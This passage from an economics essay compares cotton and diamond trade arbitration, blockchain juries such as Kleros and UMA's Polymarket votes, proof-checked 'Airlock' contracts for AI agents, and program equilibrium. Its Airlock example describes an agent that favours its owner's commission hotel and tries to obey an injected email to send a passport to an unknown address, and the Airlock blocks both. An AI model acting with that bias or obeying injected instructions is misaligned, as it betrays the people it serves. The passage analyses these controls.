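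The cotton rules mostly set fixed amounts and deadlines rather than using words such as "reasonable". Arbitrators applied them even when they thought the result was unfair, and wrote in one 1985 decision that "a penalty is being imposed unjustly". This strictness made it easier for traders to do each other favours. If a mill often keeps its loading dock open late for delayed trucks, a court may decide that late delivery has become part of the contract. The cotton arbitrators ignored such habits, so a mill could accept a late delivery and still hold the merchant to the contract the next time.

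Diamond arbitrators gave dealers much less certainty. They decided hard cases by custom, common sense, some Jewish law and, as a last resort, ordinary legal principles, and many dealers thought they tended to split the difference. Secrecy added to the uncertainty. When one dealer sold a stone without disclosing that a new process had hidden its flaws, the arbitrators imposed only a tiny fine because hardly anyone had heard of the process. They meant to punish the next offender heavily, but other dealers could not learn this from the decision because the arbitrators published no reasons.

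### What the case numbers show

The diamond club had about 2,000 members and received around 150 complaints a year. Bernstein estimates that conciliation settled 85 percent of them, which would leave 22 or 23, but she also reports that 30 to 40 went to judgment. On either figure, dealers settled most complaints. The two main cotton tribunals each decided about two cases a year.

Traders in both industries said that those who lost in arbitration nearly always paid unless they were in serious financial trouble, but neither study includes a count of unpaid awards. The small number of arbitration cases is as ambiguous as the small number of lawsuits among the Maghribis.

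In 54 percent of the Board of Appeals' cases from 1975 to 1996, the two sides clearly did not intend to deal with each other again, usually because one was insolvent, closing an office, changing owners or retiring. Another 18 percent arguably belonged in the same group. The tribunal was therefore most useful when the two parties no longer had the prospect of future business to keep them honest. Bernstein also doubts that reputation alone could have held the cotton trade together when prices moved sharply. In the example, the merchant might risk being gossiped about to gain $50,000, but the award takes that gain away.

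The case for the diamond tribunal is weaker. Dealers insisted that they offered members and non-members the same terms, even though they could not force non-members into arbitration. Non-members also rarely sued each other. If this is accurate, dealers kept their commitments mainly to protect their reputations, and non-members also hoped to join the club one day. However, some dealers left a new club in Los Angeles partly because it offered no arbitration.

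Research on private legal systems consists mainly of case studies of particular merchant groups, according to *Norms & Law* (2012). Scholars are more likely to notice a tribunal that has lasted a century than one that traders abandoned after a year, so these studies cannot show how often such tribunals fail.

### What the state contributed

*Commerce Without Law* (2017), a blog post about Barak Richman's book *Stateless Commerce*, describes the diamond market as having operated for decades "largely independent of the state". That is fair for ordinary sales, but the diamond and cotton tribunals had considerable legal support. Courts turned away members who sued despite agreeing to arbitrate. The winner of an award could have a court confirm it, under federal law in cotton and New York law in diamonds, which gave it the force of a court judgment. A diamond dealer who made his opponent go to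 court for confirmation owed an extra 15 percent for legal costs.

Courts also protected traders from the arbitrators by checking that the procedure was fair, though they did not reconsider who was right. One New York court threw out a diamond arbitration award because of private communications with the arbitrators. In another case, the court sent a dealer's dispute to an independent arbitrator after a letter circulated in the club accusing him of sympathy with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

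The cotton industry's private legal system dates from the mid-1800s, but Bernstein notes that the law did not enforce arbitration awards before 1920. Until then, associations could rely only on expulsion and damage to a member's reputation. This is good evidence that a trade tribunal can work without court enforcement, at least among people who know each other well. Most members of the Memphis exchange had offices on the same street, and over the years the exchange sponsored a debutante ball, golf tournaments and a club for cotton wives, so a merchant who broke his word lost friends as well as customers. These ties had loosened by the time of the 2001 study, but by then the law enforced awards, so the record contains no period in which the tribunals had neither court enforcement nor close social ties.

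American competition law also restricts the tribunals by preventing an association from punishing members who trade with somebody it has expelled, as medieval guilds could. Each cotton trader therefore decides for himself whether to deal with an expelled merchant. This weakens the penalty but also limits the arbitrators' power, because traders can ignore an expulsion they think unjust.

Private rules were least useful against outsiders. Diamond dealers used to hand each other stones, without a formal contract, to sell on the owner's behalf. When a dealer holding another's stones went bankrupt, courts treated them as his property and divided them among his creditors despite trade custom, so dealers began to write formal consignment agreements. Cotton merchants in the South mostly traded on a handshake until 1987, when a rise in mill bankruptcies pushed them towards written contracts.

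### Family and religion

Diamonds are small, valuable and easy to hide, so a dealer who buys them on credit can disappear without paying. Richman (2006) argues that the trade's family firms, close ethnic community and private enforcement arose to deal with this danger.

Suppose a dealer owes 100, and his good standing in the trade earns him 20 a year, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth 180 today, so he pays. If he plans to retire after two more years, it is worth only about 34, and he does better by keeping the money. But if his son will take over the business and he cares about his son's income as much as his own, the value is 180 again. The diamond club made it easier for members' children to join, and many cotton firms also passed from father to son.

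Religion added a penalty that no trade association could impose by itself. If a dealer refused to pay, the club's arbitrators sometimes took him before a rabbinical court, which could ban him from the Jewish community. For an Orthodox dealer this could be worse than losing his business, though it would mean little to a dealer from outside that community.

### How the diamond system weakened

The diamond trade was already changing when the 1992 study appeared. Laboratories had begun to issue grading certificates in the late 1970s, and a dealer named Martin Rapaport published a weekly price list. People with little knowledge of gems could now enter the market, and competition cut into manufacturers' profits. Many of the world's bourses were in Asia, and their members did not share the New York dealers' religion or family ties. Younger dealers, who knew their trading partners less well, often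 put the main terms of a deal in writing.

The world federation tried to replace gossip with formal records. Its officials proposed a shared database of arbitration judgments and a fax machine in every bourse for sending credit information. The federation's private order also depended partly on De Beers, the cartel that then controlled at least 80 percent of the world's rough diamonds. Dealers in new centres understood that to get a steady supply of stones, they had to set up a bourse with its own arbitrators.

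The club damaged its own authority by trying to stop Rapaport's price list. In the early 1980s it expelled him, officially for insulting the trade in the press but really, Bernstein writes, because of the list. The club also sued him and asked a Jewish court to shut him out of the community until he stopped publishing. Rapaport fought the expulsion in court, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, opened an investigation into the club. The commission later dropped the investigation, and the club took Rapaport back. By 1992 he was one of its arbitrators. Other dealers had no reason to shun him, because he had not broken any contracts and his list was useful to them.

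This was an attempt at capture by the members, as in the guilds, and it failed. But it left the club afraid of lawsuits, and the club began waiting for a court to confirm an award before expelling members who ignored it. Lawyers began attending hearings routinely, and arbitrators grew more reluctant to depart from New York law.

Richman's later paper, *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017), describes how trust between diamond dealers broke down in many respects as the industry changed. The retirement example shows how this can happen even if the dealers and arbitrators are as honest as before. If foreign competition cuts the value of a dealer's good standing from 20 to 10 a year, his future in the trade is worth 90 and no longer outweighs a debt of 100. If his son becomes a doctor, the family's future in the trade no longer gives him a reason to pay. The arbitrators can still decide quickly and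 correctly that he owes the money, but he has less reason to obey them.

At least three things that supported arbitration in the diamond trade had weakened. Club membership became less valuable because dealers could get information and stones more easily elsewhere, fewer dealers belonged to a community that could punish them outside work, and the New York club had become slow to expel anyone. These changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Bernstein saw similar risks in cotton, where machines had begun to grade the fibre and large firms were replacing family ones. One merchant told her that an employee who fears for his job is less willing to admit that his company is in the wrong.

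### Judges from the same trade

These tribunals did well on the first of the four questions, what the enforcer knows. The judges could examine a stone or a bale and tell whether it matched the contract. But they could not easily tell a deliberate breach from an accident, and the cotton rules set the same damages for both. Traders judged intent themselves by watching how someone behaved over several deals, and they gossiped more about those who seemed dishonest.

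The tribunals had power over a cheat almost entirely because he wanted to stay in the trade, and they had the least power over merchants who were insolvent. The cotton associations partly solved this problem, because a bankrupt merchant who wanted to return in practice had to repay other members in full, including debts that the law had cancelled.

Several features of the cotton tribunals helped keep them honest. Arbitrators' names appeared on their opinions, and the Board of Appeals sent its opinions to every merchant and mill in the two associations. If the board had consistently favoured one side, the other could have stopped naming it in contracts. All but four of 92 decisions at the Memphis exchange between 1944 and 1991 were unanimous. The diamond arbitrators gave no reasons for their decisions, so they were much harder to check.

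Bernstein finds little sign that the cotton associations kept out competitors, and they often tried to recruit new members. The diamond club had a long waiting list, mainly for lack of space, and in 1951 it faced a lawsuit over its refusal to deal with Germans after the war. Bernstein also notes that laws against discrimination now make it harder to maintain associations whose members all share a background. Some of the trust in these trades may have depended on excluding outsiders.

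An association that writes rules for its own trade has advantages over a tribunal for strangers. When cotton merchants first drew up their rules, most of them were buyers one day and sellers the next, so they had little reason to favour either side. Merchants and mills had different interests and found it much harder to agree on rules, and changing those rules usually took years. Members of an association also want to keep trading with the people who will hear about their conduct. The American Arbitration Association, which hears disputes from any business, can't rely on that pressure to make the loser comply, and its cases can take as long and cost as much as a lawsuit.

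Cotton exporters publish a public online list of foreign buyers who have defaulted. They check each complaint before adding a name, and they remove a buyer only after he pays everything he owes. The list resembles the record that the private judge keeps in the Champagne model, and it partly substitutes for a shared religion or social life when exporters deal with strangers abroad. But it works only against firms that still want to buy cotton and cannot easily do so under another name.

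## Blockchain juries that decide disputes by token vote

A list of defaulters like the cotton exporters' does little against software agents, because they can change their names in seconds. Blockchain courts avoid this problem by having the parties first pay the money into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and releases them when coded conditions are met. The program keeps the money until somebody decides who should have it, so the court doesn't need to know who the parties are, or even whether they are people.

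A program can't check whether a parcel arrived or a government signed a treaty, so it needs an arbitrator. Kleros, which has handled disputes on the Ethereum blockchain since 2019, draws a small jury at random from people who have put down a deposit. UMA, which settles disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket, opens the vote to everyone who has deposited its token. In both systems, voters who side with the majority earn money and the others lose some.

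### A case before a Kleros jury

Suppose a client has paid for a website through such a program and claims that the developer never finished it. *An Efficient and Decentralized Blockchain-based Commercial Alternative (Full Version)* (2022) describes the steps for an online marketplace that uses Kleros. The client asks for a jury and pays the jurors' fees into the program. The jurors have already deposited Kleros's token, PNK, in a court that specialises in this kind of case, and those with larger deposits are more likely to be on the jury. They read the evidence and the court's instructions. Each juror then publishes a scrambled vote, which nobody else can read until the juror reveals it, so jurors can't copy one another. The answer with the most votes wins, and the program pays out according to that result. The loser can appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so a jury of 3 grows to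 7, then 15, then 31 with each further appeal.

*Accord* (Schuh 2026) gives a worked example for a similar court on another blockchain, Solana. A client and a developer dispute 2,000 digital dollars. A jury of three costs 15, and the case takes about four days, compared with an average of 39 days at the Memphis Cotton Exchange. Each juror has deposited at least 1,000 and loses 200 if he votes against the final ruling. Jurors who voted for the ruling share that 200 and the fees.

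*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) calls Kleros the most active court of its kind on Ethereum. Its jurors had ruled on escrow payments, insurance claims and which tokens belonged on curated lists. A rival, Aragon Court, had settled fewer than 50 disputes. Kleros is usually said to have settled more than 1,000, but researchers were already quoting that figure in 2022 and Schuh still gives it in October 2026, so it shows little about recent growth. The figure also doesn't measure accuracy, because jurors who voted at random would settle just as many cases. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied how often Kleros juries were wrong.

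### Why jurors might tell the truth

The court pays jurors for agreeing with each other, because it has no right answer to check their votes against. It relies on what Schelling called a focal point. The 2020 paper explains the idea with a puzzle in which people who can't communicate must all choose the same square, and only one of the squares is black. Any square would work if everyone chose it, but most people choose the black one because they expect the others to. The true answer to a dispute is supposed to stand out in the same way, so that jurors vote for it because they expect other jurors to.

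In Schuh's example, a juror who is sure that the other two will vote for a refund earns 5 by joining them and loses 200 by voting against them. These payoffs are the same whether the client deserves the refund or is lying. So a juror who has read the evidence and sides with the developer still earns more by voting for the refund if he expects the others to vote for it because they were fooled or didn't read the evidence.

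*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) models jurors who don't care who wins and must be paid to examine the case. Under one condition on the payments, they either vote at random or all lean towards the same answer. Paying jurors to agree can therefore produce a clear verdict, but something else has to make the true answer the one jurors expect.

Bigger juries help only if jurors are right more often than not. If each juror has a 70 percent chance of being right and they judge independently, a jury of three is right 78 percent of the time and a jury of 31 about 99 percent. If misleading evidence lowers each juror's chance to 40 percent, the jury of three is right 35 percent of the time and the jury of 31 13 percent, so appealing to a larger jury makes a wrong decision more likely. Schuh also warns that jurors who share a source of information tend to make the same mistakes.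 His court admits "keys, not qualifications", so AI agents could presumably serve as jurors, but 31 agents running on the same model might be little more accurate than one.

### What it costs to buy a verdict

When every token holder can vote, an attacker can try to buy enough tokens to win. Suppose all the voting tokens together are worth M, a share *s* of them decides the vote, and the attack cuts their value by a fraction *d*. The attacker spends *s*·M on tokens but can sell them afterwards, so he loses only the fall in their value. Buying the verdict pays when his gain from it exceeds

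*s*·M·*d*.

Suppose M is $100 million, *s* is 25 percent and *d* is 20 percent. The attacker buys tokens for $25 million and sells them for $20 million, so he profits if the verdict is worth more than $5 million to him. The other holders lose $15 million, but he has no reason to take their loss into account.

The fall in value is the deterrent here, as lost future fees were in the bribe inequality. The fall may be small if users have nowhere else to take their disputes. If the tokens lose only 2 percent, the same verdict costs the attacker $500,000. He also needs fewer tokens if few holders vote. But buying a quarter of all tokens would push up their price, and if he loses the vote, he pays a penalty for voting with the minority.

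If someone buys a majority of Kleros's tokens, the other holders can also defend themselves by splitting off and starting a new version. If everybody followed them and the attacker's tokens became worthless, *d* would be 1, and buying 51 percent would cost him $51 million in the example.

Random juries also make a minority of tokens less useful to an attacker. Someone with 25 percent of the deposits has about a 16 percent chance of controlling a jury of three, but about a 0.1 percent chance of controlling a jury of 31. In a vote of all holders, the attacker can use that 25 percent in every dispute. Schuh, who is promoting a court with random juries, calls voting by all holders "weighted plutocracy".

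Bribery may be cheaper than buying tokens. A secret ballot doesn't prevent it, because a juror can prove how he voted by showing the briber the code that unscrambles his vote. In Schuh's example, a briber could win 2,000 for 400 by offering two of the three jurors 200 each to cover what they might lose. After three appeals, he would need 16 of the 31 jurors, which would cost 3,200. But jurors who are confident that the bribery will succeed have little to fear from the penalty, so they may accept less. Schuh advises using such a court only for disputes worth less than the cheaper of the two attacks would cost.

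### How UMA settles a bet

Two strangers who bet against each other have a commitment problem, since the loser would rather not pay. On Polymarket, the program already holds both stakes and needs only the result. A share in the correct outcome then pays $1 and a share in any other outcome pays nothing. The rules that Polymarket publishes for most of its markets set out these steps:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750.
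2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets back his bond and a reward.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that as well, people submit evidence for one or two days on the chat service Discord.
4. UMA's token holders vote over about 48 hours. They keep their votes secret until a second stage, as in Kleros. As OpenZeppelin (2022) describes the system, an answer needs a minimum turnout and more than half the votes.
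5. The program lets holders of winning shares collect their money.

The bond is small compared with what some people could gain by lying. If a proposer would gain $100,000 from a false proposal and lose only his $750 bond if challenged, lying pays on average whenever the proposal has more than about a 0.75 percent chance of going unchallenged. The system therefore depends on somebody watching every market.

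Sun, Stephenson and colleagues pointed out this weakness in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), which proposed more research on blockchain commitments between AI agents. They wrote that arrangements relying on monitoring and penalties do badly when cheating occasionally pays enormously, and cited incidents that had cost $20 million. They also warned that whoever decides the order of transactions on a blockchain can see what agents plan to do and act first, and that a perfectly binding commitment can still act on false information. Polymarket has since had several disputes over what information its program should act on.

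### The Ukraine minerals market

Polymarket users had put about $7 million into a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of March 2025. The two countries had not signed a deal, but the market settled as "yes" after a vote by UMA's token holders.

Schuh writes that one actor with about 25 percent of the voting power changed the outcome. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, a news report from the time, identified an account called BornTooLate.eth with about 1.3 million tokens. The two figures are consistent only if about 5.2 million tokens took part in the vote, or if the same person controlled other accounts.

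Polymarket agreed with the losing bettors about the facts but refused to refund them. According to Cryptonewz (2025), it acknowledged that the market had settled too soon, since nobody had confirmed a deal. It denied that this was a "market failure", defended UMA's voting process and promised clearer rules. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* quotes Polymarket's admission that the result went "against the expectations of our users".

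The early news report found no sign that anybody had made much money, which counts against the theory that someone bought the verdict. With the illustrative numbers above, an attacker would have had to win most of a $7 million market just to cover his losses on the tokens. But someone who already owned the tokens and didn't expect their price to fall would have needed only a small gain. He could also have won over other voters without bribing them. If a quarter of the votes are certain to be "yes", then "yes" needs just over a third of the rest for a majority, and voters who work this out may join the side they expect to win.

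### Suits, bitcoins and a peace deal

Later disputes involved more money and had less obvious answers. In July 2025, UMA's voters decided that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had not worn a suit before July. Protos' *Crypto traders 'talking to lawyers' over Polymarket's Zelenskyy suit bet* puts the market at $242 million. Totals like this generally count a share each time it changes hands, so less money than that depended on the verdict. Particle News' *Polymarket Confirms No Ruling on Zelenskyy Suit Wager and Faces Legal Threats* notes that many news outlets had called the disputed outfit a suit. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur defended the vote but promised to consider reforms.

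By December 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket itself would launch its American platform that year, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). It had opened the platform to a few testers in November, and token holders had to vote on whether that counted as a launch.

In 2026, an $85 million Polymarket market let traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins in the last week of May but disclosed the sale in a filing after the deadline. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note that confirmation outside the time frame did not qualify, and the voters chose "no". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who argued that the voters had to follow the platform's rules. That is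 a reasonable defence of the voters, but it implies that Polymarket decided the case when it wrote the note. Polymarket's rules forbid clarifications that change a question's "fundamental intent", and the two sides disagreed about what the original question was.

Two of the losing traders then sued Polymarket in New York in July for breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Polymarket states in its terms of use that it isn't responsible for how disputes turn out.

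Some disputes would be hard for any judge to decide. In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement, and traders in a $345 million prediction market disagreed over whether it was the "permanent" end to hostilities that the rules required. Dina (2026) writes in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the decision rested with anonymous token holders.

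### Who votes

Osipovich and Kessler (2026) investigated these voters for the Wall Street Journal in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the findings. At least 60 percent of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets (token accounts) held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

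Bloomberg found that nine wallets had cast about half of all the votes on Polymarket disputes over three years. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes a passage saying they had "essentially always voted together" and for the winning side. Nine careful voters who kept finding the right answer would have the same record, so it doesn't prove collusion. But a group with half the votes wins almost whenever it agrees, so the record isn't evidence of accuracy either. Because votes are so concentrated, other voters can earn their rewards by guessing what a few large holders will do. A source told DL News that people could sway a vote by pushing their arguments in the chat at the right moment, leaving opponents too little time to reply.

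Defenders of the system say that people with no stake wouldn't do the work. A voter known as Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on, and the UMA.rocks group expelled him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Wall Street Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Lambur argues that voters often face questions with no good answer. He told DL News that voters had chosen the "least bad answer" in a disputed 2024 vote on whether Donald Trump's son Barron was involved in a digital token.

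Scout has a point about expertise, since cotton and diamond arbitrators also came from the trade. But the cotton board didn't tell its arbitrators who the parties were. With UMA, the losing side often can't tell whether the voters had bet against it, because UMA hides their names.

### What has changed since March 2025

Most of the reforms limit how many questions reach a vote. Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict who proposes outcomes in a given market. To qualify, a proposer needs at least five proposals in the previous six months and a success rate of 95 percent. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent in the first month. A proposer who lies now risks losing their place on the list as well as their bond. But token holders still make the final decision on disputes, and the reform doesn't make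 their votes harder to buy.

Polymarket also stopped using UMA for bets on asset prices. Cryptonewz (2025) reported in September that data from Chainlink, a service that supplies prices to blockchains, would settle these markets automatically. Price data can settle a bet on the price of bitcoin, but it can't resolve a dispute over the meaning of "permanent".

The fall in disputes didn't last. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that UMA's voters decided 79 markets in one month in late 2025 and 230 in April 2026. The April markets had more than $1 billion in trading volume. By mid-May, more than 1,150 markets had triggered disputes in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Chepkova attributes this to the platform's growth. That growth also suggests that suspect verdicts hadn't driven many customers away, which weakens the argument that fear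 of a falling token price will deter attackers.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said that improvements are coming. In July 2026, the security firm OpenZeppelin audited a new program that connects UMA to Polymarket. The *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) lists several operators whom users must fully trust, including one who has to settle a market before the program records a result. It also describes a separate way for a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator to decide a market. These powers could protect a market from a bad vote, but they move the system back towards a central judge whom somebody could bribe or pressure.

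The vote was still in use in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a market that had reached its final stage after two challenges. But on Polymarket's American platform, the company's own staff decide the results, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?* Polymarket adopted UMA in 2022 partly, according to Chepkova, to support its claim to be a decentralised system beyond the reach of American regulators.

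### Sure payment, doubtful verdict

Blockchain juries can punish more reliably than any enforcer discussed so far. The loser can't avoid paying by refusing, going bankrupt or disappearing, because the program already holds his money. The private judge and the diamond club could only threaten a cheat's future trade, but this penalty works even on someone who doesn't plan to trade again.

But the program can take only what somebody has deposited. It can't hold a loan, because the borrower needs the money to trade with. As in the loan game, few borrowers have spare money to deposit instead. So these courts suit bets and payments for work much better than credit, and they exclude people who can't afford to lock up their money.

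They also know less about a dispute than a trade tribunal does. A cotton arbitrator could examine a bale himself, while a blockchain juror sees only the files or links people send him. The smart contract cannot detect a wrong verdict, so the court can enforce it as easily as a right one.

A large advantage of counting tokens instead of people is that an AI agent that makes a thousand copies of itself gets no extra votes unless it also buys more tokens. The fake identities that ruined ratings in the agent registries therefore don't help it here. The drawback is that a rich enough agent can outvote everybody else without making any copies.

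## Contracts that software enforces without a judge

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the October 2026 paper on agreements between AI agents, proposes preventing breaches, whereas a blockchain jury only rules on them afterward. A program controls everything the contract covers and carries out an agent's action only if the agent first proves that the action complies with the contract. The threat of future losses then matters much less, because an agent that can't break the contract doesn't need assets to forfeit or a reputation to protect.

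### A holiday arranged by an agent nobody trusts

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency built the second agent and runs it, so the family can't inspect it. The two sides sign a contract with three rules that must hold at every moment:

- Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros.
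- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also has a goal: confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa. The family hands over a 300-euro fee beforehand, and the agency receives it once its agent proves that it has reached the goal. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

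The agency's agent runs inside a sealed-off program called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the fee. It can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use one of the contract's tools, such as booking a hotel or sending the passport. Each request goes through the same steps:

1. The Airlock shows the agent the current records, except for anything the contract hides, such as the passport's contents.
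2. The agent chooses an action and writes a proof that it can't break any of the rules, whatever the hotel or bank replies.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. If it accepted the agent's own wording, the agent could prove something trivial instead.
4. A small proof checker goes through the proof. The authors use the core of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.
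5. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action and records the result. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

Prices and bookings can change while the agent is writing a proof, so the proof must allow for changes over a set number of the Airlock's regular checks. The proof expires after those checks.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that puts the agency's interests first. The agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded score. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8, and books a night for 900 euros. When it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, it tries to comply, but the Airlock blocks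 that too. Its first claim for the fee fails because it comes too early. The claim succeeds once the consulate has granted the visa and all three nights are booked, and the family cannot withhold the money.

The agent cannot find a valid proof of a false statement, so the Airlock works without detecting the agent's bias or the fraudulent email.

A fixed rule could also protect the budget, for example by capping each night at 600 euros. But that rule would block a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, although the total of 1,900 is within the budget. An agent that only has to prove it will stay within the budget could choose that plan too. Finding a proof can be hard, but the agent does that work, and checking the proof is much easier.

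### The payment ledger

To protect the budget, the Airlock must keep track of money that the agent has committed but nobody has charged yet. When the agent wants to pay a merchant, the Airlock first writes the most it may cost in a ledger. Only then does it ask a payment provider to issue, say, a single-use virtual card with that limit. For every payment,

amount charged ≤ limit on the card ≤ limit in the ledger.

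The agent must prove that the new limit and all those already in the ledger add up to no more than 2,000 euros, so merchants can't charge more than that in total.

Suppose instead that the Airlock recorded spending only when a receipt arrived. After issuing a card for 900 euros, it would still show nothing spent, so the agent could get another card for 2,000, and the family might have to pay 2,900. Because the Airlock records the card's limit first, the agent has only 1,100 left. The protection also continues after the contract ends, because the ledger already covers any late charges.

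In another of the paper's examples, a company lets an agent run cloud computing jobs within a budget. The jobs keep adding to the bill until they have shut down, so if they cost 10 a minute and take up to five minutes to shut down, the Airlock must always keep 50 in reserve. A routine that the agent doesn't control checks the bill at intervals and stops the jobs in time to stay within the budget.

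This kind of control could in principle protect the loan of 100, which a blockchain court can't do. The Airlock could let B's agent spend the money on goods but not withdraw it, and buyers could pay into an account from which A takes her 120 first. B would not need a deposit. But every purchase and sale would have to go through the Airlock, and the contract would have to stop B from selling the goods to a friend for almost nothing. A could still lose money if the trade itself went badly.

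The paper proves that, under seven assumptions, the protections the parties specified hold at every moment, whatever the agent does. It also proves that the agency can collect its fee only if its agent has reached the goal, and that payment or refund begins by the deadline. The definitions and proofs are written in Lean so that others can check them.

The paper reports no trials with real agents, so we don't know how often agents would find proofs before they expire, or what a typical contract would cost. It recommends that future tests count completed tasks as well as breaches, since an Airlock that refused every request would have no breaches. Budget proofs are mostly simple arithmetic, which Lean's existing tools can often do automatically. Writing a contract that accurately expresses what the parties mean seems harder.

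### What the proofs leave to trust

The proofs cover the Airlock's records, not the family's money or hotel rooms. The payment provider still has to refuse any charge above a card's limit. If it lets merchants go 5 percent over, the family could pay 2,100 euros. The Airlock can allow for this by recording higher limits, but only if it has been given the tolerance.

The hotel is harder to control. An authentic confirmation proves that the booking service sent it, but the hotel can still give the room to someone else. If it does this after the agency has collected its fee, the family must rely on a court or on the hotel's concern for its reputation.

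The paper suggests that the parties list every such assumption before signing, along with who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. Deposits or insurance could cover some failures, but the paper leaves the design of these remedies to later work. The contract moves much of the commitment problem from the agent to the services it uses. This is still useful because a bank or hotel chain usually has more to lose than an agent that can change its name.

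The guarantee also depends on the agent having no other way to act. If the agent could use the family's bank account directly or delete an entry from the ledger, it could overspend without submitting a proof. Secrets can also leak if the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model.

Even if all the services behave, the contract may say the wrong thing. The paper gives the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. If the dates differed, every step would still pass the check, but the trip would be unusable. The formal goal of the paper's own travel contract requires a room each night without naming a place, so three hotels in three cities would satisfy it. The paper proposes AI assistants that draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for absurd outcomes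 that the contract allows. Such a search would also help a party notice clauses that unexpectedly favour the other side.

A contract can also do exactly what its parties want and harm somebody else. The paper warns that binding commitments can make threats more credible and sustain harmful coordination. A blackmailer whose threats nobody believed could make them believable by adapting the routine that refunds the family after 30 days, so that it published stolen documents after 30 days unless the victim paid. Two sellers could also bind their agents never to go below a certain price, so that neither could secretly undercut the other, as cartel members often do.

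The authors suggest requiring approval or disclosure for some contracts before anyone can use an Airlock. They don't say who should decide, and write that this "requires a broader institutional account". Whoever decides would have power over every agent that depends on the system.

### Programs that read each other

Another approach, called program equilibrium, lets agents make their moves depend on each other's code. Its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so both defect and get 1.

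In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each then gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This works even if the two meet only once and nobody else hears about it.

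Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold him down to. This includes bad outcomes, since two programs that always defect are an equilibrium, so the players still need to settle on a better pair of programs.

The matching program is also fragile, because adding even a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoid this by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate. They can cooperate with programs whose code differs from theirs, and they never cooperate with one that defects. Different kinds of proof-based program can also cooperate with each other, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different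 Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), which traces the matching idea back to 1984.

A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs could go on simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version that prevents this by cooperating with a small probability ε and simulating the rest of the time. If ε is 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. An opponent that always defects can exploit this program only one time in twenty, so it earns 1.2 on average, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating. With more players the method needs changes, because each simulation can set off several others.

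Programs could also help agents share secrets. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors show its rival how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also discover the country's weak point, which the rival could then attack. In the paper's scheme, a program reveals its secret only if the other side's program has committed to the agreed response. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as a model of ideal cooperation "without a third-party mediator", though they noted that systems at the time lacked such abilities.

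Language models can now read and write simple programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. When models wrote programs to play against each other, those told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

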